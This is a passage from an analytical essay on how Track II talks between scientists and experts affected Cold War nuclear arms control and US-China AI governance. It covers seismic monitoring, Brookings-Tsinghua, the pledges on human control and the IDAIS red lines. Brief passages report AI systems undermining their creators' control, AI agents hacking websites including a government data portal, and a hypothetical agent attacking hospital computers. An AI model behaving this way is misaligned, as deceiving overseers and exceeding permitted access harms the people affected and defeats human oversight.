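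Doty, Panofsky and the physicists Richard Garwin and Sidney Drell also informally advised Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser and the chief American negotiator, while he negotiated the treaty. Some of them were talking to Soviet scientists during the same period.

### Seismic stations in Kazakhstan, 1986

The 1963 treaty left out underground tests because the Soviet Union would not accept the inspections that the United States demanded on its territory. For the next two decades, American opponents of a complete ban could argue that the Soviets would cheat undetected. A seismometer close to a test site can detect much smaller underground explosions than one in another country, but the Soviet Union had not allowed anyone from the West to install one near its test sites.

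Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 without inviting an immediate exchange of inspectors. At a Copenhagen conference that October on Niels Bohr's proposal for an "open world", the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a friend of Gorbachev's, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was already promoting a plan for seismic stations in both the United States and the Soviet Union.

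The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences signed an agreement on 28 May 1986 to set up three stations around each country's main test site. It was meant to show that verification was no obstacle to a test ban, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). Velikhov urged the Americans to come within about a month. Members of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's inner circle, strongly opposed opening up without getting the same in return, but by July American seismologists were taking measurements less than 200 kilometres from the test site. In *An appreciation* (2025), von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues imply that this speed helped the project survive.

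These scientists brought home a physical record rather than a report of what the other side intended. On 8 August Representative Edward Markey held up the first seismogram in the US House of Representatives. The House voted for a one-year halt to American tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviet Union continued its own halt. In September 1987 American and Soviet scientists set off three large chemical explosions near Semipalatinsk to find out how sensitive the stations were.

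At first, though, the project showed more about access than about verification. The Soviets were not testing, so the stations had no nuclear explosions to record, and Moscow had not decided whether to let the Americans monitor any later tests. Cochran told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that the Soviets might not want outsiders to measure their explosions precisely, and that the instruments would pick up a secret test. In October, the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that US officials had refused to let Soviet scientists visit the American station sites because the scientists did not represent their government.

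The Soviet scientists were private in form only. Velikhov said the project was non-governmental because Washington had not proposed official work, according to a July 1986 newspaper report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. But the Communist Party's Central Committee put him in charge of the Soviet side and told its propaganda department to publicise the "new move" in the press and on television. One American scientist said in the Los Angeles Times article *Seismology Experts* that he strongly suspected motives other than science, though he still expected to do valuable experiments.

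He was surely right on both counts. Gorbachev had already decided to stop testing, and the visitors helped him put pressure on a US government that had not. That explains why he let them in, but the recordings were still useful because his motives did not affect the seismometers' readings.

The effect on American policy is harder to establish. Von Hippel and his colleagues link the House vote in 1986 to a 1992 law that set a deadline for ending American tests, and that law to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. They took part in the work they describe, and wrote about it as a tribute to Velikhov after his death. The Soviet Union resumed testing and held its last test in October 1990. The United States continued until September 1992, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000). By then the Cold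 War was over and the Soviet Union had dissolved, which is a more obvious reason for Congress to stop paying for tests.

The project did make further breaches of Soviet secrecy easier. In 1987 Velikhov and the NRDC organised a visit to a radar in Siberia that violated the ABM Treaty because it stood far inside the country instead of at its edge. Three years later the Soviet government decided to tear it down. In 1989 Velikhov and the NRDC tested ways of detecting a real nuclear warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. The government went ahead with the test despite objections from Yuli Khariton, the Soviet counterpart of Oppenheimer.

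### Chinese weapons scientists and the test ban

Panofsky went to Beijing in May 1988 to advise on a particle collider, but he also wanted to start talks on arms control. He chaired the committee of the US National Academy of Sciences that had been meeting Soviet scientists since the early 1980s. On 23 May he met about thirty Chinese scientists and analysts, a guest list he had called "somewhat frightening" in his diary. They included Yu Min, the chief designer of China's hydrogen bomb.

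Zhu Guangya, the technical leader of the nuclear weapons programme, did not come. He mattered most because a regular dialogue needed his support. T. D. Lee, a Chinese American physicist who knew both men, arranged a lunch for the next day, and Zhu promised to do his best.

Formal talks began that October. Hu Side, a weapons scientist who led many of them, later explained that Zhu had cleared the dialogue with the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Zhu did not attend the sessions, but his scientists reported to him every night, and he suggested what they should ask and what opinions they should express. The US government also briefed the American participants beforehand and encouraged the effort. Neither side published anything.

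Both sides learned things that their governments could use. Hu explained why China saw little point in a partial ban that allowed small explosions. A hydrogen bomb uses a smaller nuclear explosion, called the primary, to set off the rest. The primary was the main problem for designers and usually had a force below 10 kilotons, so a limit at that level would let experienced countries keep working on it. In private conversations, the Americans also heard that China had softened its conditions for joining official arms control talks.

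Garwin, who attended from the first October meeting, wrote in 2014 that the dialogue's achievements included China's signing of the test ban treaty. Panofsky believed the dialogue had probably helped persuade China to give up its claim to "peaceful" nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. He Zuoxiu, a Chinese physicist who had argued with Panofsky about these explosions, did change his mind, but he said this was because of the radioactive pollution and not because of Panofsky. Wang says only that the dialogue may have helped with the treaty, and that its effect is hard to judge because Chinese archives are closed.

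The order of events does not help Garwin much:

- **October 1993.** China declared that it would work to conclude a test ban treaty no later than 1996.
- **March 1994.** Du Xiangwan, a senior weapons scientist who had been in the dialogue since October 1988, was certain that China would sign, but only after a few more tests. He told Siegfried Hecker so in Beijing, according to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*.
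- **May to August 1995.** Japan suspended its grants to China after a Chinese test, then froze them for the rest of the year.
- **January 1996.** France carried out its last test, which left China as the only country still testing.
- **29 July 1996.** China carried out its last test and announced a moratorium.
- **24 September 1996.** The treaty opened for signature, and China signed straight after the United States, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

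Gill and Medeiros attribute China's decision to sign mainly to foreign pressure, concern for its image and a divided debate at home. China had called for nuclear disarmament for decades, and refusing to sign would have meant opposing a treaty that most developing countries wanted. A former Chinese negotiator, writing in China Daily (2014), also recalled "great pressure" from the United States. Gill and Medeiros add that China signed despite deep reservations among its military scientists. This weakens the claim that American scientists persuaded Beijing, because they had been meeting with China's weapons scientists.

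The reservations made sense. A Stanford paper, *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, concluded that a ban would restrict China's nuclear programme more than any other country's. In *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, Zou Yunhua, Zhu's assistant and a participant in the dialogue from the start, summarised China's reasons for signing the treaty. Her summary includes the need for a peaceful environment in which to develop the economy and China's existing, effective nuclear force, but does not mention the dialogue.

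China also got much of what it wanted from testing before it signed. Hecker cites the researcher Hui Zhang, who counts seven Chinese tests between 1992 and 1996 and considers them instrumental in modernising the arsenal. One took place on 7 October 1994, the week Hecker was visiting the Chinese weapons laboratory in Mianyang. His hosts had told him openly that they wanted a few more tests, but they did not tell him about that one.

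Contact may also have helped the weapons programme, because a government warned of a coming limit has time to build before it applies. Wang writes that Zhu and his colleagues used their knowledge of foreign arms control to advise their government on building weapons as well as limiting them. In 1986 they persuaded it to speed up testing because they expected the United States to propose a ban, and they did so again in 1992. The 1986 advice came before the dialogue, and the American proposal was publicly known by 1992, so the scientists hardly needed the meetings to give the advice in either year.

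There is better evidence that the dialogue built China's expertise in arms control than that it changed China's decisions. In 1990 Zhu met with colleagues to expand the staff working on arms control. He helped establish arms control physics as a branch of applied physics in China and start training students in it. When the treaty negotiations began in 1994, China submitted many working papers and argued over verification in detail. Without these specialists, China might still have signed the treaty, but it would have had more trouble assessing the terms.

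### Conditions of success

All three contacts reached powerful people. Velikhov could talk to Gorbachev, Zhu answered to the Central Military Commission, and Doty's group had access to Kissinger. The Soviet and Chinese scientists had this access because they held state positions, which also left them less free than other scientists to choose what message to deliver.

The subjects also suited inspection. Satellites could photograph missile defence sites and radars, and seismometers could record explosions. This mattered more than having scientists at the talks, because seismic records left less room for disagreement along political lines. In 1959 Panofsky led the American delegation in official technical talks on detecting nuclear tests in space. He noticed that whenever the two sides disagreed, the Soviet scientists thought verification would be easier than the Americans did, and each side's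 view was the one its government wanted to hear. He called the attempt to separate science from politics "essentially a failure".

In each case, at least one government was already open to a deal. Washington wanted limits on missile defence before Moscow did, Gorbachev had stopped nuclear testing before the Americans arrived, and China's leaders were under heavy pressure to sign. A later series of unofficial US-China talks on nuclear weapons had experts and money but lacked this advantage. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency spent about $5 million on the talks over 15 years. According to CGSR, a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, the agency ended its support in 2019 because Chinese participation had declined and China still would not agree to an official dialogue.

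That failure suggests that a willing government matters more than a good channel. Three successes and one failure are too few to prove this, especially since people remember the successes because treaties followed. But Bohr's failure in 1944, despite his access to both Roosevelt and Churchill, supports the same conclusion.

### Which conditions hold for AI

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has offered to stop any AI work the way Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing. Scientists' access to officials is also limited. The Asia Society noted that American officials have not seriously engaged with China's leading AI scientists.

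Private ownership also makes access harder. The Soviet state owned the test site at Semipalatinsk, so a political decision was enough to open it. American companies own the leading American models, so a scientist who wanted to show a Chinese colleague how a model behaves would need the company's permission and might need the government's. But ownership also gives companies some freedom to act alone. The NRDC started a joint project without waiting for Washington to propose one, and a company could likewise publish its safety test results, or let outsiders repeat the tests, before any treaty required it.

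The biggest difference between controlling nuclear weapons and controlling AI is verification. A trained model is a set of files that someone can copy to another building without leaving anything for a satellite to photograph. Data centres are easier to find and chips are easier to count, so an agreement to limit hardware would be closer to the ABM Treaty. But the number of chips shows how much computing a country could do, not what the chips are used for. Inspectors need to use a model to check its abilities, and they may learn commercial or military secrets by doing so. Even seismic monitoring worried the Soviets, although seismologists could measure an explosion from a distance without seeing the bomb.

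AI incidents are closer to nuclear tests in this respect. If an AI agent run from one country breaks into a hospital's computers in the other, the hospital may have records of the attack, which its government can examine without asking anyone's permission. Scientists from both countries could agree beforehand on what such records should contain and how to read them. Proving who ran the agent would still be harder than it is for seismologists to locate a nuclear test, because an attacker can work through computers in a third country.

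## US-China expert talks on military AI and the pledges on human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who takes part in Track II talks on military AI, told KPBS that the agreement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level". If he is right, outsiders brought the two governments to a position they would not have reached alone, which sceptics doubt has ever happened.

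### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a Track II dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman take part on the American side, and Xiao Qian is Edelman's Chinese counterpart. According to Brookings, the teams met in neutral countries, with funding from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. They wanted to find out how each country decides whether to use AI in a military system, and whether the two sides could agree on limits.

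The teams have also been building a glossary, which they planned to publish in stages. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six terms, which included "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than looking for wording that both sides could accept.

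Comparing definitions can expose misunderstandings before anyone signs an agreement. Suppose one government uses "autonomous weapon" only for a machine that nobody can call off once it starts. A promise not to build autonomous weapons would then restrict that government very little, but a rival with a broader definition would think it had won a large concession.

By April 2024 the teams also held some positions in common:

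- Weapons that use AI should comply with international law, including the rules that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.
- Such weapons should operate under "appropriate" human oversight or control.
- Humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons and be responsible for it.

The position on nuclear weapons is very close to what Biden and Xi affirmed seven months later. The position on other weapons is much looser, because an officer who approves every shot and one who switches on a system and leaves it running for a week could both claim to exercise appropriate oversight.

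Hass says in the Brookings podcast that progress over the years was "very jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue would suddenly become much more productive. That makes it hard for a funder or official to judge the dialogue by its latest session.

### Essays on terrorists and criminals

Members of both delegations have also written about the use of AI by terrorists, criminals and other malicious groups. They published a lead essay and three separately signed replies, so nobody had to accept anyone else's wording.

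In the lead essay of *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries agree on what their AI models should refuse to help with in hacking and in chemical and biological work. Otherwise attackers will use whichever country's models are laxer, which he calls "safety arbitrage". He also suggests that the two governments share information about people who have tried to misuse models, including examples of their prompts. He proposes emergency channels as well, because a criminal group could make an attack on one country look like it came from the other.

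Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, both from the Chinese delegation, accept in their replies that the danger is real but disagree about what countries should give up to deal with it. Qi wants cooperation to start with small steps, such as each country adopting its own basic safeguards, and warns against broad limits on the spread of AI. Zheng opposes "comprehensive technology denial" and thinks two countries cannot manage the danger alone. Zheng argues that governments kept nuclear weapons from terrorists partly by controlling critical materials, but that capable AI models are cheap and widely available. An American official would probably see a complaint about chip controls in both replies.

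Michael O'Hanlon, an American delegate, doubts that technical measures will be enough while the major powers are hostile to each other. Biological laboratories and computers are harder to monitor than weapons that require large, distinctive sites. He supports sharing information about dangerous actors and screening people who want to make genetic material, but he ends by urging China and Taiwan to find a formula for coexistence.

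Zheng recommended that the governments revive their official AI dialogue and focus it on this kind of misuse. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue, and Scott Bessent described its aim in much the same way. But MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the turning point came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. The news would have worried officials whether or not they had read essays by Track II delegates, though the essays may have helped them decide what to discuss.

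### The talks in Thailand

Shanahan has described a different series of Track II meetings. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a May 2024 session, based on interviews with Shanahan and a former senior American official who asked for anonymity. The article does not name the organisers. AI was first suggested as a topic for the series in about 2018.

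When Shanahan joined in about 2020, the participants were working on shared definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. He says that the two sides misunderstood each other for some time. When an American said "system", for example, the Chinese word might be translated back as "platform". They understood their differences only after both sides had written down their definitions.

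The participants also acted out crises. In one exercise, an algorithm error caused one imaginary country's weapon to hit another country's plane and kill the pilot. The players soon saw that, in a tense relationship, nobody would believe the strike was unintended unless the first country's government had already done a great deal to make its systems safe and its testing visible.

According to the former official, the exercise was "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw the need for detail. This is an American's account of the Chinese side coming to accept the American view, so a Chinese participant's account would be useful. The exercise still makes sense, because a promise to keep humans in control of weapons would not help either government explain a pilot's death.

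The group then turned to testing, including what should happen after an accident. Neither country is likely to let the other investigate its military accidents, so the participants tried to write standards for each country to investigate its own. Each side would need some reason to trust that the other had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The American participants hoped to finalise their proposed standards in Thailand.

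One discussion of acceptable error rates became heated. As the former official remembers it, a Chinese official said something like "we need a 75% safety level". The Americans asked whether he would really accept a 25% risk of an accident. He asked in reply what the loss would be, and suggested "one dead American".

He may have been joking, as the former official acknowledges, and the story depends on one anonymous person's memory of what somebody on the other side said, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as Chinese policy. But the story does show why numbers are useful in these talks, since two delegations can agree for years that weapons should be safe and find out that they mean different things only when somebody proposes a figure. If the speaker held office at the time, the story also suggests that some sessions in this series were really Track 1.5.

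The American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices before going to Thailand and planned to meet them again afterwards. The anonymous participant described debriefing old colleagues "over a beer" and hoped the Chinese participants did something similar. The former official assumed someone at every meeting was gathering intelligence on the Americans and did not mind, because a spy's report might get their message to Beijing faster.

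An anonymous participant also told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the November 2023 summit without Track II talks. The participant argued that AI is complicated, so officials need to feel comfortable with it before they recommend it to their leaders. That is plausible, but officials had other reasons to take up the subject. ChatGPT had been public for a year, and both governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety two weeks before the summit.

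### Why the Geneva meeting went badly

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, at about the same time as the meeting in Thailand. They produced no decisions or joint statement. Few people had expected any, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024), and both governments said they were satisfied to have exchanged views. But they never held a second round, and explanations of why differ on several points.

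MacCarthy and Schonander blame the choice of delegates. They say the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. By their account, the conversation then drifted from the risks of AI to politics and trade. This is difficult to reconcile with the Asia Society's complaint about generalists with little technical skill. Both descriptions of the American team could be partly right, since Chhabra and Center held policy posts and may have had technical experts with them.

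The two sides also wanted to talk about different things. The Chinese delegates pressed the United States to relax its limits on technology exports and proposed joint research and development projects. American officials may have seen this as a distraction from safety, but a Chinese official would find it odd to discuss managing advanced AI without mentioning the chips that China needs to build it.

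Hass blames poor preparation and calls the talks "diplomatically unprepared", but China-US Focus reports that months of preparation preceded the meeting. The accounts can both be true if the preparation settled who would meet and when, but not what they would try to agree on. As a long-standing member of a Track II dialogue, Hass also has some reason to blame the officials rather than the advice they had received.

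Zheng also cites "domestic political transitions" in the United States and differences in how the two governments saw the threat. The change of president may explain why no second round followed, but it cannot explain what happened in May, six months before the election.

Years of unofficial talks did not prevent any of this, perhaps partly because the advice was too broad. Shortly before the Geneva meeting, Brookings suggested that officials discuss unintended military escalation, attacks on hospitals and power grids, dangerous pathogens, election deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated media. Any one of these could have filled a first meeting, and the list gave officials little help in choosing among them.

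Some of the advice may also have gone to the wrong offices. The Americans in the Thailand series briefed the Pentagon, but a White House aide and a State Department official led the delegation to Geneva. China-US Focus suggested in June 2024 that future rounds might include the defence departments, so those departments had probably not played much part in the Geneva round.

Better briefings could have fixed both problems, but they could not have resolved the dispute over chips. Scholars on both sides could predict that China would raise export controls and that the United States would refuse to discuss them, but the scholars had no authority to offer a compromise. MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep export controls out of the AI talks, which is sensible if Beijing agrees, though it evidently had not agreed in Geneva.

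### The nuclear pledge of 2024

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The main events came in this order:

| When | Unofficial talks | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| About 2018 | AI becomes a topic in the series that later met in Thailand | |
| October 2019 | The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue begins | |
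| 2022 | | The Pentagon's nuclear posture review promises to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2023 | | Biden and Xi endorse official talks on AI |
| April 2024 | Brookings reports that both teams want humans to control nuclear use | |
| May 2024 | Experts meet in Thailand | Officials meet in Geneva without a joint statement |
| November 2024 | | Biden and Xi affirm human control over nuclear use |

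This order of events fits Shanahan's view. The experts reached the position first and published it, and the American experts had ways of telling their government about it. But the same years of talks also came before Geneva, and nobody credits them with that result, so the order of events alone is weak evidence that Shanahan is right.

MacCarthy and Schonander offer a simpler explanation. They believe that each government already considered human control a good idea for its own reasons, and that neither made its policy depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement", they write, not whether either would follow the policy. Brookings published their commentary even though it runs one of the dialogues that could claim credit for the pledge.

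The American half of this explanation is well supported, because the 2022 review had already stated the policy. The Chinese half is harder to check, and MacCarthy and Schonander cite no evidence for it. China had declined to sign an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI that more than 50 other governments supported. But it may have objected to American authorship or to other parts of the text rather than to human control of nuclear weapons.

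Still, Beijing plausibly wanted the policy anyway. Few leaders of any country would want to let a machine decide on nuclear war, the most important decision they could ever make. If so, in terms of the games described earlier, each government would do best by keeping humans in control whatever its rival did, and neither would need an intermediary to reassure it before it acted.

MacCarthy and Schonander are also arguing for a policy. They want official AI talks to be an exchange of information without bargaining, and they present the pledge as a possible model. An account in which the two governments bargained hard over the pledge would support their argument less well.

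If they are right, unofficial talks could still have helped with the part that was negotiated. A government may hold a policy and still hesitate to announce it alongside a rival. It might fear that the other side will refuse at the last minute, or will use the announcement to demand wider talks on nuclear weapons. Scholars who had discussed the question for years could tell each government that the other would probably agree, and could warn it which words the other would object to. Sarah Beran describes officials using Track II talks in a similar way before the two militaries resumed contact.

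KPBS paraphrases Shanahan as saying that the informal talks "helped tee up" the agreement, and this smaller role is believable. His own words, "only possible", are a stronger claim. Supporting it would take evidence that, without the talks, Beijing would have remained unwilling to agree or stayed silent in Lima. Shanahan took part in the unofficial talks, not the official negotiation, and he gives no example of a Chinese official who changed position because of them.

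Edelman and Hass did not make the same claim in their July 2026 podcast. When Hass asked what Edelman would say to people who are cynical about Track II, Edelman talked about deniability, new ideas and how little time officials have. Neither man mentioned the pledge, though their own dialogue had reached the same position months before the presidents did. Their silence should be given little weight, because the conversation was short and people in this work are usually discreet.

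Even if the unofficial talks deserve much of the credit for the pledge, the result was modest. The pledge created no inspections or penalties, and Zheng, who belongs to the Chinese delegation in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, calls it "largely symbolic". Zheng does see some value in it as proof that the two countries can agree on risks neither would accept. But if both governments already wanted the policy, we can learn little from the pledge about whether unofficial talks could help with a policy that either would have to be persuaded to adopt.

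### The understanding of November 2026

Bessent described a broader understanding after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. He told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the Trump administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He said in the same sentence that such systems should not be "autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

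A rule that requires human involvement in any military decision is broader than one that covers only major actions. An air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would break the first rule but probably not the second. Bessent may have meant the narrower rule, because later in the interview he said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

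"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which Biden and Xi used in 2024. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but may not control it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned in VOA's report that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

China's account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026), which relays the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. It does not mention military decisions. The language was not new, since Stan (2026) had already used the phrase in the headline *‘Always under human control’*, about Xi's September visit to Washington.

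The two accounts are compatible. The presidents may have gone further in conversation than the Chinese summary did, and China may prefer a phrase that also covers civilian AI. But the only source for the military part of the understanding is Bessent, who was presenting it as one of the major achievements of the president's trip. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

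A rule on ordinary military decisions would also be harder to keep than the nuclear pledge. Liao says China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act faster than an opponent. Waiting for a human takes time, so each military would gain if only the other one waited. MacCarthy and Schonander explain the 2024 pledge as both sides announcing what they wanted to do anyway. That explanation therefore fits this understanding less well. Each government would want a way to check on the other, and Bessent did not describe one.

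The reports by Reuters, VOA and Global Times do not mention unofficial talks in connection with the understanding. Neither does Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report, which points instead to an official route, reporting that Bessent had already met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set up the AI dialogue. On 10 November, nine days before Shenzhen, Bessent said that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times. He was speaking to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs Track II dialogues, but there is no sign that the idea came from his audience.

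The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had agreed on human oversight of AI weapons at least two and a half years earlier. That is even weaker evidence of influence than in the nuclear case, because a government could have got the idea almost anywhere. Hardly anyone who works on military AI argues in public for weapons without human oversight.

The experts' more distinctive contribution is their detailed work, but the privacy of the talks limits its use. Liao complained after Shenzhen that there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start a war or make one worse. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Participants in the Thailand series had been acting out such accidents for years, so some of these scenarios may already exist in notes they agreed not to publish.

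## Joint statements and shared research by AI scientists

Scientists who meet to discuss the dangers of civilian AI publish much more than the military experts do. They have issued joint statements since 2023, so anyone can compare what they asked for with what governments and companies did afterwards. Some also do research together.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses "coordination" for parties that state a shared view or goal and then act separately, and "collaboration" for parties that do a job together. By these definitions, signing a joint statement is coordination and writing a paper together is collaboration. Collaboration is better evidence that two groups can work with each other, because each has to rely on the other to finish.

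### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yao won the Turing Award, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The group has met five times.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in 2023. The signatories warned that uncontrolled development of frontier AI could pose "unacceptable risks to humanity" and called for coordinated action on research and governance, according to the series' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. The website dates the meeting to 31 October, days before the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration. Governments usually negotiate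 such declarations before a summit opens, so the scientists probably had little chance to change the text.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, issued in Beijing in March 2024, was much more specific. It proposed red lines under which no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, carry out cyberattacks or help people build weapons of mass destruction. It also said that scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, though this gives the physicists generous credit.

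Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying and Xue Lan signed the statement in Beijing, along with the chief executive of Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and the head of research at ByteDance. No signatory listed an American frontier AI company as an employer. The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. A press report reproduced in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* described the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. But expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything, and neither government has adopted the red lines.

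Zhipu came closer than any other company to adopting the red lines. Two months after its chief executive signed them, the company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that AI developers made at a summit in Seoul. Developers in other countries made the same pledges, so Zhipu may have joined mainly to keep its place among them. China's government did not join the statement that other governments issued in Seoul.

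The third dialogue, in Venice in September 2024, was about enforcing the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the organisers' 2024 announcement. The signatories called AI safety a "global public good" and asked governments to treat it as an area for cooperation despite their rivalry. They made three proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness.** Each country would set up an authority to register the AI systems within its borders. These authorities would agree on red lines and warning signs, and an international body would coordinate them, according to a New York Times report reposted by Portside.
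- **Safety assurance.** Developers would have to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. The text appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.
- **Verification research.** Governments and others would pay for research into ways of checking safety claims made by developers or states.

The signatories also suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. They were less precise about when AI might match and surpass human intelligence. In a passage quoted by Futurism, they wrote that experts expected this "in the coming decades", and that many thought it was imminent.

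The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 covers a small part of the emergency proposal. It does not create an international body, and *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the channel has no enforcement or verification mechanisms.

The Shanghai dialogue in July 2025 focused on deception. The signatories wrote that some AI systems had already shown an ability and tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked governments to make developers evaluate advanced models, try to provoke them into misbehaving, and monitor them before and after release. They also called for red lines that countries could verify, and for research into systems designed to be safe from the start.

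The scientists again met senior Chinese officials and company executives. Hinton discussed AI safety privately with government officials, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. China's leaders could also hear such warnings elsewhere. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at a conference in Shanghai the same month that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. He had signed none of the four statements.

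Two of the five dialogues took place in China and none in the United States. IDAIS describes meetings with senior Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai, but no comparable meeting with American officials at any of the first four dialogues. If the scientists have influenced the US government, they have probably done so by other means.

The fifth dialogue, in London in 2026, addressed cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. The signatories urged governments to protect critical infrastructure, strengthen the safeguards on frontier models and improve their ability to evaluate them. They also predicted that within a year, non-state actors with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). People may disagree over what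 counts as "some", but they should be able to judge the forecast by the middle of 2027.

The London signatories chose almost the same subject Bessent had named in May for the official talks. Tsinghua published its account of the London meeting on 3 June, about three weeks after the Trump-Xi summit. The scientists may have helped shape the official agenda or adapted to it. Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos gave scientists and officials the same reason to worry.

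The red lines have gained more supporters but are still not binding. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists and politicians asked governments to agree on global AI rules by the end of 2026, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late*. On 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

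The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI had by then admitted that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. On a plain reading of the Beijing statement, these agents had crossed a red line. No international body existed to rule on that or decide how to respond.

### Company scientists in Geneva

In July and October 2023, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met quietly in Geneva with experts from Tsinghua and other Chinese institutions. According to a March 2024 press report reposted by Today in the Markets, leading AI companies had been meeting Chinese experts privately.

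Privacy was a sensible precaution because the company researchers had first-hand knowledge of unreleased models. But the participants issued no joint statement, so outsiders cannot compare the group's conclusions with later policy.

### The October 2025 agreement

The National Committee's Track II dialogue on the digital economy involves different people. Dennis Blair, a former US director of national intelligence, led the American delegation at its October 2025 meeting in Beijing. The other Americans included a Stanford scholar, an insurance company executive and Paul Triolo. None of the eight Americans worked for a frontier AI developer or had signed an IDAIS statement.

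Even so, the consensus agreement that they and their Chinese counterparts published has much in common with the scientists' statements. The delegates told the two governments to promote AI safety red lines together, at the United Nations and elsewhere. They also wanted leading AI laboratories and safety experts to hold a high-level dialogue on loss of control, protected from pressures in the wider US-China relationship.

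This may not be independent support for the scientists' proposals, because the two groups were connected. Xiao Qian and Liang Zheng, who were in the Chinese delegation, hold senior posts at the Tsinghua institute that Xue Lan directs, and Xue had signed three IDAIS statements. His colleagues may have brought the ideas with them.

Some of the agreement's other recommendations on AI are more unusual:

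- Neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure.
- The two governments should hold talks on AI safety and security that concentrate on "interoperable" evaluation methods. Each country could then keep its own tests, while the other would be able to understand the results.
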